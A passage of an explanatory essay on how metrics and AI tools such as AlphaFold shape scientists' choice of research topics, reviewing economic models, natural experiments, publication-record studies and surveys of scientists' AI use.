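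In 2013 the state legislature ordered a new test. The state's planning office chose vehicle miles travelled, the total distance that a project causes people to drive, and the rule became mandatory statewide in July 2020. Traffic delay by itself no longer counts as environmental harm from a new development. The state suggested that new housing should generate 15% less driving per resident than the existing average, and that cities could generally presume that projects near good public transport were acceptable.

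The replacement is easier to defend because it follows the purpose of the law more closely. The legislature could also impose it on traffic departments that had built their models, standards and expertise around delay, whereas New York's fire department was under no comparable order to publish property losses. But distance driven is also a proxy. It does not measure who can afford the housing, and builders have objected that the test adds costs on the edges of cities, where many families move because homes are cheaper. A rural town without buses may have no practical way to meet the suggested standard.

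Outside environmental review, cities can still set standards for traffic delay in their own plans, and many ask developers to study it. Residents who sit in traffic every morning have good reason to care about delay, even though it was a poor guide to pollution. A developer may therefore have to pass both the delay test and the environmental one, and a road improvement that helps with one can make the other harder to pass.

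## Experiments and natural experiments on what researchers choose to study

A city adopts a model once, so nobody can observe the same fire department making decisions both with and without it. Researchers' choices are easier to compare because a new dataset or tool often helps with some genes or proteins but not others. Economists have used these differences to test whether researchers favor the genes or proteins that the dataset or tool helps with, and whether they would have done better to study others.

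One possible result is the streetlight effect, named after the joke about a man who searches for his keys under a streetlight because that is where he can see. Hoelzemann, Manso and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Streetlight Effect in Data-Driven Exploration* that even sensible people with accurate data can do much the same.

### A known option that is good enough

In their model, several researchers choose among projects over two rounds. Suppose there are five researchers and five projects, and each project has a 50% chance of being worth 0, a 30% chance of being worth 5 and a 20% chance of being worth 10. The researchers know these odds but not the value of any particular project. They choose one at a time and can see what the others have already picked. After the first round, everyone learns the value of each project that somebody tried. In the second round, they can keep their project,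 switch to one that someone else tried or try a new one. Researchers who pick the same project each receive its full value, which is roughly like many scientists building on one published result.

If nobody knows anything at the start, any project is worth 3.5 on average:

0.5·0 + 0.3·5 + 0.2·10 = 3.5

No project looks better than another, so the researchers spread out and try all five. The chance that at least one is worth 10 is 1 − 0.8⁵, or 67%. In the second round everyone moves to the best project, which is worth 8.2 on average, so each researcher expects a total of about 11.7.

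Now suppose a database shows in advance that one project is worth 5. A researcher who tries an unknown project instead gets 1.5 less on average in the first round, but has a 20% chance of finding a project worth 10 and gaining an extra 5 in the second. That chance is worth only 1 on average, so all five researchers choose the known project in both rounds. Each gets a total of 10 instead of 11.7, and no one finds a project worth 10.

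| What the researchers learn in advance | Average total for each | Chance of finding a project worth 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.7 | 67% |
| One project is worth 0 | 11.1 | 59% |
| One project is worth 5 | 10 | 0% |
| One project is worth 10 | 20 | 100% |

The group does better after learning of a failure than after learning of a modest success, because an explorer bears the whole loss from exploring but shares the benefit. An explorer gives up 1.5 by trying an unknown project once, while the chance of a better second round is worth 1 to each of the five researchers, or 5 in all. If four of them tried the four unknown projects and the fifth took the known one, they would average about 11.75 each, slightly more than with no data. The data would therefore not harm a group that could agree on who explores, and a funder that paid for all five laboratories could arrange this. Nobody in the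 model overvalues the known project, so laboratories can collectively explore too little even when each has its own priorities right.

The trap depends on how valuable and how rare the best projects are. If they were worth 15 instead of 10, exploring would be worthwhile even for a purely self-interested researcher. If they were extremely rare, exploring would not be worthwhile even for the group. Competition also weakens the trap, because researchers who can't benefit from a crowded project have to look elsewhere.

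Automated discovery could produce known, decent options of this kind. A laboratory with an evaluator can often find out in a few days roughly how much a search will gain, whereas a project on a hard-to-score question might yield nothing or a great deal. This is only an analogy, however, because the returns from all projects in the model are measured in the same unit, and a hospital has no such unit for comparing shorter queues with better explanations.

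### Gems in the laboratory

Hoelzemann and colleagues tested the model in December 2024 with 180 students in Vienna. In each round, five players chose among five mountains, each hiding a topaz, a ruby or a diamond. Players knew that 60% of the gems were topazes, the least valuable kind, 20% were rubies and 20% were diamonds. In some rounds the screen showed one of the gems in advance.

When the players saw a ruby, the share of hidden mountains they explored fell by 39 percentage points. In rounds that contained a diamond, they found one 56 percentage points less often than players who saw nothing. (The paper's introduction gives this as 56%, but its results table is in percentage points.) Their earnings fell by only about 5%, because rubies still paid well. Seeing a topaz made no clear difference.

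In another version, only the first three players to choose a mountain earned anything from it. Seeing a ruby then had no clear effect on earnings. It reduced the discovery of diamonds by about 24 points, though that estimate is rough. When only the first player earned anything, the streetlight effect disappeared.

The experimenters chose gem values for which their model predicted a trap. The game therefore shows that people fall into the trap when rewards follow that pattern, but it does not show how often rewards in real research follow it.

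### Leads on the genes behind diseases

Hoelzemann and colleagues also examined real searches for the genes that cause diseases. In 1982, a study linked Tangier disease, a rare condition that leaves people with very little "good" cholesterol, to a gene called APOA1. The link was moderately promising and attracted follow-up work, but the actual cause was another gene, ABCA1, which scientists identified only in 1999. Early work on Gardner syndrome, an inherited disorder of the colon, found only weak leads, and scientists searched more widely. They found the cause in 1991, eight years earlier than for Tangier disease, although the two diseases had received similar numbers of publications.

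To test whether this pattern is general, the economists used a database that scores the evidence linking each gene to each disease. They called the top 10% of links breakthroughs, the next 30% medium and the rest low. They then compared diseases whose best link before 2000 was medium with diseases whose best link was low.

The paper gives two sets of results. In the introduction, which covers 3,864 diseases, those with a medium early lead were 16 percentage points less likely to have a later breakthrough, with an average delay of 2.8 years. In the main results table, which covers 4,760 diseases, the figures are 10.5 points and 1.7 years. The differences are in the same direction, but the smaller figures are safer to rely on because the table shows how they were calculated.

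The delay remained when the economists looked only at diseases that eventually had a breakthrough, so it can't be due only to diseases that may have no strong gene to find. They also followed individual diseases over time and found that after a medium discovery, the number of new genes explored per paper dropped by about 24% of its average level. It had not been falling beforehand. A harder problem is that a link's score rises with the number of sources that support it, so the score partly measures how much scientists have already studied the gene.

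The economists also looked for something that would give some diseases an early medium lead for reasons unrelated to the disease, and they found it in laboratory mice. Many human genes have a close counterpart in mice, which makes them cheaper to study, and these genes appear in the scientific literature 2.6 years earlier on average. If many of a disease's candidate genes with mouse counterparts are medium leads, scientists are likely to come across one early just because mice are convenient to study. For Tangier disease, 7 of the 27 candidates with mouse counterparts were medium leads, compared with 2 of 23 for Gardner syndrome.

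The estimated harm was much larger when based only on the differences that came from mice, at 60 percentage points and almost 16 years. But the comparison group for this estimate included diseases that already had a breakthrough before 2000, which makes the medium group look worse. The method also assumes that the mix of mouse-shared genes affects later success only through what scientists found early, but a disease with many medium genes might also have fewer strong ones. The mouse evidence is therefore more useful for the direction of the effect than for its size.

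The effect was about 17 percentage points in the quarter of diseases with the fewest lead scientists. In the quarter with the most, it was not statistically significant, as the model predicts, but the estimate is so imprecise that the effect could have been just as large.

### A tool that needed templates

Data can draw researchers toward well-studied subjects, and so can software that depends on existing data. Biologists usually determine a protein's shape by growing crystals of it and recording how they scatter X-rays, but the recording lacks some of the information needed to reconstruct the shape. A method called molecular replacement gets around this by starting from the known shape of a similar protein. In 2003 a program called Phaser automated the method, but it was useful only where someone had already determined a similar protein's shape.

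Kim (2023), in *Shortcuts to Innovation*, sorted proteins into clusters of similar ones. "Bright" clusters had at least one solved protein and "dark" clusters had none, so the software Phaser could help only with the bright ones. After its release, biologists solved more structures in bright clusters relative to dark ones. The new structures were technically better but less important. Biologists learned less from them about what the proteins do, and the structures had less influence on publications and patents.

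This comparison assumes that bright and dark clusters would have followed similar trends without Phaser. Kim found no divergence before 2003, and the result held when Kim compared clusters that had looked equally likely to contain a solved protein. It is less certain that anything was lost, because if software makes minor proteins easy enough to be worth solving, the average importance of new structures falls even if nobody gives up work on a major one.

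### Researchers who use protein shapes

Unlike Phaser, AlphaFold could predict a shape for almost any protein. Its developer, Google DeepMind, made about 365,000 predicted shapes free to everyone in July 2021 and more than 200 million a year later. Hill and Stein found that biologists kept running as many experiments as before. They also studied the much larger group of researchers who use protein shapes in other work.

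Their comparison relies on a gap in knowledge before AlphaFold, when experiments had determined the structures of only 8% of 547,000 well-documented proteins. AlphaFold's predictions added little for those proteins but a great deal for the other 92%. Excluding papers about the structures themselves, research on proteins without experimental structures rose by 16 to 25% relative to research on those with them, depending on how one counts papers that cover several proteins. By 2024 the relative increase had reached 35 to 40%.

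One of these papers came from the laboratory of Andrea Pauli, a biochemist who studies how sperm and egg fuse in zebrafish. Her team knew that an egg protein called Bouncer was essential, but not how it recognized sperm. They got the shape of a sperm protein, Tmem81, whose role in reproduction was unknown, from AlphaFold. They used it to work out that three sperm proteins might join together to recognize Bouncer, then confirmed this in experiments.

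The weakest assumption is that papers on both groups would have grown at the same percentage rate without AlphaFold. Before AlphaFold, the solved proteins had 9 to 18 times as many papers each, and research on neglected proteins can grow faster for many reasons, such as scientists running out of good questions about famous ones. The two groups did follow similar trends from 2017 to 2020, which gives the assumption some support. Hill and Stein also estimate that from 2022 on, the average number of recorded papers was about 39% lower than before for solved proteins and 29% lower for unsolved ones. This is probably because the database's curators, who link papers to proteins by hand, had not caught up. If they dealt with newly prominent proteins first, the difference in growth between the groups would look larger than it was.

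Citations offer a partial check on whether AlphaFold caused the increase. In 2024, papers on unsolved proteins cited the main AlphaFold papers about 50% more often than papers on solved ones did, but only about 2% of all the protein papers cited them. If AlphaFold caused the whole increase, it was responsible for roughly a quarter of that year's papers on unsolved proteins, and most of those papers did not cite it. That is possible, since scientists often fail to cite their tools, but some of the increase may have had another cause.

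It is even less certain that early drug research did not rise. Hill and Stein counted published tests of whether candidate drugs bind to a protein, and estimated a 2% rise for unsolved proteins relative to solved ones. The margin of error runs from a fall of about a fifth to a rise of about a third, so drug research may have responded as strongly as basic research. The count also misses tests by the many companies that never publish them.

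*AI predictions and the expansion of scientific frontiers* (Sun, Choi and Yin, 2026) found a similar widening with different data. The study used a language model to identify 248,191 biomedical papers that seemed to use structural information. The share of these papers on genes lacking an experimental structure had been falling until 2021, but by 2025 it was 5.6 percentage points above what the earlier trend implied. Papers that mentioned genes but used no structural information showed no comparable change.

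Sun and colleagues' comparison has a flaw that Hill and Stein's avoids. Before AlphaFold, a biologist who worked on an unsolved protein had little information about its shape. After 2021, the same biologist could add a predicted shape to a paper and join the group that Sun and colleagues were counting, without having changed subject. Hill and Stein counted papers about each protein whether or not they used its shape.

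### Researchers who determine protein shapes

The studies disagree more about the biologists who determine protein shapes by experiment. Sun and colleagues examined 245,396 structures in the public archive, counting a protein as novel if no earlier deposit shared at least 70% of its sequence. Before AlphaFold, the novel share of new deposits fell by 1.2 percentage points a year. The decline then stopped, and by late 2024 the share was 4.4 points higher than if the earlier trend had continued. This contrasts with a *Nature* study of 41.3 million papers, which associated AI with a narrower range of topics.

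The 4.4-point estimate assumes that the earlier decline would have continued in a straight line. A share can't fall by the same amount every year forever, so the decline might have slowed without AlphaFold. Sun and colleagues answer that the change appeared mainly in papers that cited AlphaFold and among proteins whose shapes it predicted with confidence. The confidence pattern is good evidence, but the citation pattern is weaker because a biologist who has already chosen an unfamiliar protein has more need of a predicted shape and so more reason to cite AlphaFold. A commissioned study by Innovation Growth Lab (2025), a policy research group, found that AlphaFold users produced more novel structures, but laboratories that prefer unfamiliar proteins may also have adopted the tool sooner.

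Mohnen and Gans (2026), in *How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion. They measured AlphaFold's coverage of 530,495 proteins, meaning the share of each protein it could predict with confidence, and compared how experiments changed for proteins with high and low coverage. For a fully covered protein, total structure deposits rose by 41%, and deposits for already solved proteins rose by 64%. First structures of unsolved proteins did not increase. The newly solved proteins tended to be close relatives of solved ones, and structures from new protein families became less common.

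AlphaFold was trained on proteins that biologists had already studied, and it predicts best where it has many related sequences to compare, so its coverage is not random. Laboratories might have turned to such proteins after 2021 for reasons unrelated to AlphaFold. Mohnen and Gans allow for this by letting proteins with different histories follow different trends, but this adjusts only for differences they could measure.

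The conflict may come partly from different definitions of novelty. Sun and colleagues would count a protein that shares 60% of its sequence with a solved one as novel, but Mohnen and Gans would place it close to existing knowledge. The studies also differ in what they compare. The first compares the whole field with its own past, and the second compares proteins with one another. The field could therefore have stopped becoming more cautious while its new work still clustered near familiar proteins.

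According to Hill and Stein, a 2026 working paper by Jerry Qian found that structural biologists moved away from proteins that AlphaFold predicts very well, especially proteins that few other scientists needed. This suggests that predictions replaced some experiments, whereas Mohnen and Gans found more experiments on well-covered proteins. Qian compared proteins within narrow classes, so the shift could be real even though Hill and Stein saw almost no change in how well AlphaFold predicted the average protein that biologists chose. Any such comparison assumes that biologists would not have lost interest in the well-predicted proteins anyway. They might have, because these were often the proteins whose relatives they had already studied most.

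If Mohnen and Gans are right, the narrowing could reinforce itself, because today's structures become training data for the next prediction system. A laboratory that solves the structure of a very unusual protein improves future predictions for everyone but bears the cost alone, like the explorer in the streetlight model.

### Where a tool helps most

Sun and colleagues suggest a reason why some tools narrow research and others widen it. For each project, they compare the chance of success with the tool and without it:

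r(z) = h_post(z) / h_pre(z)

Here *z* is how far the project lies from existing knowledge, h_pre is the chance of success without the tool and h_post is the chance with it. If the ratio *r* falls as *z* grows, the tool helps most with familiar projects and draws researchers toward them. If *r* rises, it does the same for unfamiliar projects.

Suppose a biologist succeeds 60% of the time with a familiar protein and 10% of the time with an unfamiliar one, and both cost the same to study. The unfamiliar protein is the better choice only if success with it would be worth more than six times as much. In this invented example, two tools change that threshold in opposite directions:

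| | Success with familiar protein | Success with unfamiliar protein | How much more the unfamiliar one must be worth |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tool | 60% | 10% | 6 times |
| Tool that needs templates | 90% | 10% | 9 times |
| Broad prediction tool | 66% | 20% | 3.3 times |

Both tools make the biologist more productive, and neither makes any protein harder to study. The template tool still leads the biologist to set aside unfamiliar proteins, because the time they would take could now produce more if spent on other proteins.

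This accounts for most of the results. Research narrowed with the early gene leads and Phaser, which gave researchers more to go on where they already had something. AlphaFold widened the research of people who use protein shapes because it helped them most where they had nothing. The experimenters are a less clear case because AlphaFold made unfamiliar proteins easier to solve but also made it easier to run more detailed experiments on familiar ones. So a prediction for every protein doesn't guarantee a wider search if the predictions are still most useful near what people already know.

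Genetics offers another test of broad coverage. In a genome-wide association study, researchers look across the genome for differences between people with and without a disease, so they don't have to choose a gene beforehand. Tranchero (2022) found that the links between genes and diseases from such studies were spread over much of the genome and often involved neglected genes. These links were also more scientifically valuable, on average, than those from studies that targeted particular genes, though the targeted studies did better for well-known genes.

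Wide searches also produce many false leads. Tranchero (2023), in *Finding Diamonds in the Rough*, reports that the average paper from a genome-wide study presented 14 new links, of which 12 turned out to be false. Patent applications on a link more than doubled after such a study reported it, and over a third of them pursued false links. If companies had picked links at random, about 86% would have done so, which means companies must have filtered out many false links. Companies that had already studied the gene filtered best. Companies that hadn't responded more strongly to the reported links and made more mistakes.

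Even when an experiment covers every gene, researchers choose which results to write about. *Understudied genes are lost in a leaky pipeline* traces how genes that have received little study drop out between the genome-wide test and the published report. The paper cites earlier evidence that the choice of genes does not reflect their biological importance. It also presents a tool to help scientists find neglected genes in their own results, though they must still decide whether those genes are worth the risk.

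### The contest behind AlphaFold

These studies compare genes with other genes and proteins with other proteins, so none directly compares scored with unscored problems. But if the explanation above is right, an AI search tool should have an effect more like Phaser's than AlphaFold's, because it raises the chance of success only where an institution has an evaluator. AlphaFold is the best evidence that this effect need not be final, since it came from a scored problem itself.

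Every two years since 1994, the organizers of a contest called CASP have asked computer scientists to predict protein shapes that experimenters have worked out but not yet published, then compared the predictions with the real shapes. The main score runs from 0 to 100. Hill and Stein describe it as roughly the percentage of a protein's building blocks that the prediction puts close enough to their true positions. Judges considered a prediction scoring 90 as accurate as an experiment. Until 2016 the winners' averages seldom passed 40. AlphaFold's first version reached nearly 60 in 2018, and its second nearly 90 in 2020.

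The score was easy to compute only because experimenters had spent decades determining the structures of proteins by slow, expensive methods. They had mostly chosen the proteins to answer particular questions about diseases or cells, and the resulting structures happened to give computer scientists data for training and testing.

The contest score covered only part of what biologists wanted to know. Mohnen and Gans describe three broad questions about a protein: what shape it folds into, how it moves and changes shape as it works, and how it joins with other molecules. Only the folding question could be stated cleanly as a computational problem, and it was the first one AI answered. This looks like a selection effect, although biologists had also wanted to solve the folding problem for its own sake for fifty years.

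Mohnen and Gans found that structures showing proteins in new shapes, or bound to drugs and other molecules, then became more common. Much of this was further work on familiar proteins, so it counts as narrowing if we look only at which proteins biologists have solved. But experimenters also shifted effort from the question with the best score to questions that had been much harder to score, as we would expect from the bottleneck argument.

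AlphaFold could have this effect because its product was useful to people working on other problems and DeepMind gave it away. Solving many scored problems yields no such product. For example, a better operating-theatre timetable may free some staff time, but it doesn't give a doctor a new way to explain a diagnosis.

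## Publication records and surveys of scientists who use AI

The studies of AlphaFold's effects cover one tool and one part of biology. In *Artificial intelligence tools expand scientists’ impact but contract science’s focus* (*Nature*, January 2026), Hao, Xu and colleagues looked at many kinds of AI across 41.3 million papers from 1980 to early 2025. Scientists who used AI published more and were cited more, but papers that used AI covered a narrower range of topics than other papers did. AI was also most common in topics with plenty of data, which might mean that it draws research toward whatever is easy to measure.

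### Finding the papers that used AI

Hao and colleagues chose six natural sciences: biology, medicine, chemistry, physics, materials science and geology. They left out computer science and mathematics because people in those fields develop AI as well as use it.

They trained the language model BERT to recognize AI papers from their titles and abstracts. They first trained it on papers from eight AI journals and conferences, alongside a random 1% of the other papers. They then used its results to find more journals and conferences that mostly publish AI work, and trained it again on those. The model classified 310,957 papers as AI papers, or 0.75% of the total.

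Twelve experts checked the classifier by labelling 1,320 papers without seeing its results. Three experts read each paper, and they agreed almost completely. Measured against their labels, the classifier had an F1 score of 0.875 out of 1. This score combines the share of flagged papers that used AI with the share of AI papers that the classifier flagged. The classifier wrongly flagged one geology paper because it used the words "representing" and "deep" in their ordinary senses.

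The check gives little evidence of how many AI papers the classifier missed. AI papers are so rare that a random sample of 1,320 papers would include only about ten. The experts' sample probably contained many more, in which case its F1 score doesn't apply to the whole collection. If even 1% of the papers the classifier labeled as non-AI did use AI, it missed about 410,000, more than it found.

What counts as AI is also debatable. One of the most common methods in the flagged papers is principal component analysis, a statistical technique that predates computers. But if a biologist got an idea from ChatGPT and didn't mention it in the abstract, the paper would not be flagged.

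### Gains for individual scientists

Scientists who had published at least one AI paper produced 3.02 times as many papers a year as those who hadn't, and received 4.84 times as many citations. Junior scientists who used AI took an average of 7.33 years to lead their first project, 1.37 years less than those who didn't.

Much of the gap in output could arise even if AI did not help anyone's career, because scientists who write more papers have more chances to be counted as AI users. Suppose every paper has the same 0.75% chance of involving AI. A scientist who writes 5 papers then has about a 4% chance of counting as an AI user, and one who writes 50 has a 31% chance.

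Hao and colleagues therefore also compared 11,019 scientists who first used AI in the third year of their careers with 1,926 who had similar citation counts at that stage but never used it. By the tenth year, the AI users were getting 24% more citations a year. In a similar comparison of scientists matched on early output, the AI users were publishing 10% more papers. Even these figures may be too high, because scientists who went on to publish a lot had more chances to use AI and so were less likely to stay in the group that never did.

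A gain of 10% could still matter to someone competing for a job. According to an article in Issues in Science and Technology (2026), narrow measures of productivity reward speed and volume, which makes AI attractive regardless of its effect on rigour or understanding. The article cites a 2025 survey in which 58% of researchers used AI tools, up from 37% a year earlier. Only 22% of American respondents thought AI would improve the quality of their work. These researchers face incentives similar to those of Holmstrom and Milgrom's teacher, who receives a bonus for test scores.

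AI papers also received nearly twice as many citations each as other papers, but they scored lower on disruption, a measure of how often later authors cite a paper without also citing the work it built on. This suggests that AI papers more often extend existing lines of research than start new ones.

### Measuring the breadth of research

To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues used another language model to turn each paper into a point, so that papers with similar content lie close together. They drew 1,000 AI papers and 1,000 other papers from the same field, found the centre of each group and measured how far the most distant paper lay from it. They call this distance the group's knowledge extent:

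KE = max ‖pᵢ − c‖

Here pᵢ is the position of paper *i*, and c is the average position of the group. They repeated the draw 1,000 times. The median knowledge extent of AI papers was 4.63% smaller than that of other papers. It was smaller in all six sciences and in more than 70% of the 200-plus subfields.

The real points have 768 coordinates, but groups of five papers on a line show how the measure works:

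| Positions of the five papers | Centre | Knowledge extent | Average distance from centre |
|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −2, 0, 2, 4 | 0 | 4 | 2.4 |
| −1, −1, −1, −1, 4 | 0 | 4 | 1.6 |
| −3, −3, 0, 3, 3 | 0 | 3 | 2.4 |

Four of the five papers in the second row share a topic, but the row's extent matches the first row's because the fifth paper is far from the others. The third row has a smaller extent than the first, although its papers are just as far from the centre on average.

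Repeated sampling limits the effect of any single unusual paper, but unusual papers can still affect the result if most samples contain one. If 1 paper in 500 is very unusual, about 86% of samples of 1,000 will contain at least one. A few more unusual papers in the non-AI group could therefore produce a difference in extent. Hao and colleagues also calculated entropy, which depends on how evenly papers are spread across topics rather than on the most distant paper. AI papers again looked more concentrated, so outliers probably don't explain the whole result.

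Shared vocabulary is harder to rule out as a reason AI papers look narrow. The classifier selects papers whose titles and abstracts mention AI, and the second model places papers according to their text. A paper on earthquakes and a paper on rocks from Mars may sit closer together because both describe a neural network. Papers that all used electron microscopes would probably look narrow too. Hao and colleagues compared AI's citation pattern with that of nanotechnology to see whether it was unusual. A similar comparison of breadth would show whether AI papers are narrower than papers that share some other method.

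Even if AI papers cover less ground, science as a whole may not have narrowed. Suppose the first row of the table is a field before AI, and scientists using AI then add three papers at position 0. The AI papers are very narrow, but the field still reaches from −4 to 4. It shrinks only if those scientists would otherwise have written papers further out. The *Nature* abstract says that AI "shrinks" the range of topics, but the 4.63% figure comes from comparing two groups of papers, which doesn't show what AI users would have studied without AI. Hao and colleagues acknowledge that they can't fully establish cause and effect.

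Hao and colleagues also measured follow-on engagement, or how often papers that cite the same original also cite one another. Ten papers that cite the same original form 45 pairs, and if one paper cites the other in 9 of those pairs, follow-on engagement is 20%. Engagement was 22% lower for AI papers, or about 7 pairs instead of 9 in this example. Hao and colleagues take this as a sign that scientists crowd around popular AI papers without building on one another's work.

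Engagement may be lower for AI papers simply because they get about twice as many citations. When the number of citing papers doubles, the number of possible pairs of them roughly quadruples, but each paper still has room for only so many references, so engagement tends to fall.

They also found that the papers citing an AI paper spread over a range 3.46% larger than the papers citing a non-AI paper, which points toward wider research. So although AI papers resembled one another more, scientists used them in more varied ways. AlphaFold is similar, since it came from a narrow contest but helped people study neglected proteins.

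### Data and the choice of topic

Hao and colleagues sorted the papers into 1,883 topics and looked for features of a topic that went along with heavy use of AI:

| Feature of the topic | How they measured it | Correlation with AI's share of papers |
|---|---|---|
| Plentiful data | How often titles and abstracts used words such as "data" and "dataset" | 0.24 up to 2014, 0.36 from 2015 to 2022, 0.43 since 2023 |
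| Earlier impact | Average citations of the topic's non-AI papers | Weaker than 0.1 |
| Earlier novelty | Average disruption of the topic's non-AI papers | Weaker than 0.1 |
| Funding priority | How likely the topic's AI papers were to have funding, compared with the average | Weaker than 0.1 |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two quantities rise together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they have no straight-line relationship. The latest correlation for data is 0.43, which accounts for about 18% of the variation between topics, far more than any of the other features does.

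Earlier impact hardly mattered, which suggests that AI use was not simply concentrated where science had been most fruitful and makes the result for data more worrying. The funding result measures how often AI papers in a topic had funding, not how much money the topic received, so it can't rule out that funders had moved money toward measurable topics as a whole.

Counting the word "data" is also a rough measure of how much data a topic has, because authors may write about data when they lack it. AI papers nearly always need a dataset, so they may raise the count in topics where AI is common. The correlation could have risen over time partly because topics in the early years had so few AI papers that their AI shares were mostly noise.

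When Hao and colleagues divided topics into ten tiers by how much data was available, AI papers were still narrower than other papers within every tier. So a move toward data-rich topics can't fully explain why AI papers look alike. Shared vocabulary would produce this pattern, and so would scientists using AI on the same few questions within each topic.

Having plenty of data is also different from having an easy metric. Packing eleven hexagons requires no data, yet a computer can score any answer immediately. A hospital may have a hundred thousand letters from patients and still have no agreed way to score kindness. Biomedical researchers also have large datasets, but *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) describes each of their tests as slow, costly and only partly informative.

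Plentiful data and easy scoring do coincide in some areas. Medical imaging, one of the most common subjects of AI papers in medicine, has both large collections of scans and a ready score, agreement with a doctor's diagnosis. To separate the two factors, researchers would need to rate topics on both and see which better predicts the use of AI. If data mattered and scoring didn't, the *Nature* results would be evidence of a streetlight effect but not of a bias toward easy metrics.

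The study is also a poor guide to automated discovery. Its data end in early 2025, before Google announced AlphaEvolve, and only about 4.8 million of the papers date from 2023 or later. The results for those papers are in the same direction as the overall results, but Hao and colleagues call them preliminary. They also excluded mathematics and computer science, the fields where automatic scoring is easiest and where any pull toward scored problems might therefore be stronger.

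Hao and colleagues got similar results from 23.6 million of the same papers, all of which also appear in a more selective database. This shows that the findings don't depend on obscure journals, but another team still needs to test them independently, preferably with a different measure of breadth.

### More hypotheses than anyone can test

Publication records appear months or years after scientists choose a project, and they omit the options scientists considered and dropped. Surveys can cover both recent choices and dropped options. In September 2026, Google, Google DeepMind and MIT FutureTech, a research group that studies the economics of computing, released *AI in Science: Early Insights* (Codreanu, Imas and colleagues, 2026). It draws on about 15 million interactions with Google's AI model Gemini, an inventory of more than 2,600 specialized AI models such as AlphaFold, and a survey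 of more than 600 scientists.

Nearly half of the scientists used AI every day, and they said it saved them an average of almost seven hours a week. They put most of that time into more research. This partly fills a gap in the reports from AlphaEvolve's customers, who said the tool freed their engineers but didn't show what the engineers did next. But "more research" could mean another round of optimization or work on a long-neglected question about patients.

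In Hall (2026), *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments*, the lead author Mihai Codreanu also says that 46% of those who save time spend more than a quarter of that time checking what AI produced. For someone who saves seven hours, that is more than an hour and three quarters.

About 44% of the scientists said that their main bottleneck had moved to later stages, such as experiments and data collection, in the past two years, and 41% said that their backlog of untested hypotheses had grown. These results fit the economic models in which cheaper work at one stage makes the next stage more valuable. But they are only weak evidence of a move toward hard-to-score values, because scientists usually agree on what would count as success in a laboratory experiment, even if it is slow.

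A backlog also makes the choice of what to test more important. Suppose a laboratory can run 10 experiments a year. If it has 12 good ideas a year, it can test most of them, and a slight preference for safe ideas makes little difference. If AI raises the number of good ideas to 40, the laboratory must turn down 30, and the same preference can remove almost every risky idea.

In Gamble (2026), *The Next Bottleneck in AI for Science*, Codreanu discusses this problem with the writer Annelies Gamble and suggests that AI could score hypotheses for feasibility, novelty and expected value. Gamble points out that the hard part is deciding how to weigh these, since one idea may be easy to test but minor and another expensive but far more valuable. A laboratory could probably estimate feasibility much more accurately than value, so it might rely on feasibility. The backlog from one scoring process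 could then lead laboratories to adopt another. Codreanu and colleagues did not assess the quality of the waiting hypotheses, so nobody knows how much science loses by leaving them untested.

The survey also asked how AI affects the choice of projects. According to Gamble, about half of the scientists said that AI encouraged safer projects in their own work, while most said that it had broadened research agendas and raised ambitions in their fields. Both could be true, since a chemist might use AI to find a method in an unfamiliar field and then apply it to a problem that is almost certain to yield a paper. But scientists may also find it easier to believe that their field is ambitious than to report a risk they took themselves, so their answers about their own work seem more trustworthy.

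Half is a large share, and the survey is some of the most direct evidence so far that scientists feel pulled toward safe work. But work can be safe without being easy to score, or the reverse. A historian of medicine can write a safe paper that no computer could grade, and a search for a better algorithm can fail after weeks of computing. The survey is therefore better evidence of a drift toward caution than of a drift toward metrics.

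Google has a commercial interest in these results because it sells the tools. The lead authors work for Google or Google DeepMind, though others come from universities. One author, James Manyika, published a promotional article in the same week, *Building AI to accelerate science and improve lives* (Manyika, 2026). This conflict of interest is a reason to be cautious about the seven hours, but less of a reason to doubt the growing backlog, the checking or the safer projects, since the company gains little from reporting them. The sample is a bigger problem. Hall notes that the scientists came from online panels, which may have attracted frequent users of AI.

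### What scientists ask AI to do

Two other AI companies published similar studies in November 2026. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed more than half a million messages from 1,819 scientists on a ChatGPT plan for academic researchers. Reading and writing accounted for over half of the average scientist's messages. Neither activity has a simple score, so most of this use looks very different from the automated discovery of algorithms. Cheap AI help is available for some work that an automated evaluator can't grade.

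The scientists also asked ChatGPT for ideas, often about what to investigate when they were exploring a new direction. When they already had a particular question, they usually asked it to criticize or refine the question. If AI narrows the range of topics, it is more likely to do so when scientists ask it what to investigate, because thousands of people may receive similar suggestions. *58万条ChatGPT消息揭示科学家如何使用AI* (许, 2026) reports this warning from Elisabeth Bik, a consultant on scientific integrity, citing *Nature*. Liao said in the same article that it remains unknown how many AI-generated ideas end up in papers.

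Anthropic's *How scientists use Claude* (2026) covers about 207,000 research sessions. Data analysis made up 33.7% of the sessions with the company's chatbot and 48.1% of those with its coding tool, but an estimated 27.6% of researchers' time, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Study Finds Claude Research Use Centers on Data Analysis* (2026). The scientists Anthropic surveyed rated coming up with ideas and gathering data as more important to their results than data analysis.

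A Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), adds that the fifth of tasks where AI is most capable made up two to four times as large a share of scientists' Claude use as of their research time. Scientists hardly used Claude for the fifth where AI is least capable, which includes most physical work. A language model rated the capabilities, so the ranking may partly reflect errors in its ratings.

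Scientists thus use AI where it works best, which isn't always where they think the most important work is. This would be a bias only if they also shifted their own effort toward the work AI does well. Someone who gives the data analysis to Claude may do so to have more time for ideas. Records of AI use can't show where scientists' own effort goes, because they don't include the hours spent thinking, talking to patients or looking after mice.

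### What self-reports can show

Scientists can probably say fairly accurately whether they used AI yesterday and whether they have more untested ideas than they can handle. Their estimates of how much time AI saved them are less reliable. In the OpenAI survey, 251 scientists estimated that coding for research would take almost three times as long without AI. Alex Glynn of the University of Louisville responded that people, especially AI enthusiasts, are bad at judging their own productivity. Scientists would find it even harder to say what they would have studied if AI didn't exist.

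Better surveys could avoid some of this guesswork. Researchers could ask a laboratory to list its planned projects before it gets an AI tool, and ask two years later which ones it had finished, postponed or dropped. The scientists could then say whether the reason was cost, career pressure or a change of mind.

Surveys of scientists who use AI also miss people who leave a field or never enter it. This may matter most in mathematics, because a computer can check a proof written in a formal language. Hall reports that AI companies have recently turned to generating proofs, and that some of the results have led to accusations of scooping academics. If AI can find proofs more cheaply than people can, universities may hire fewer people to look for them. Automation could then push people out of a scored field rather than draw them in, even while the field produces more results.

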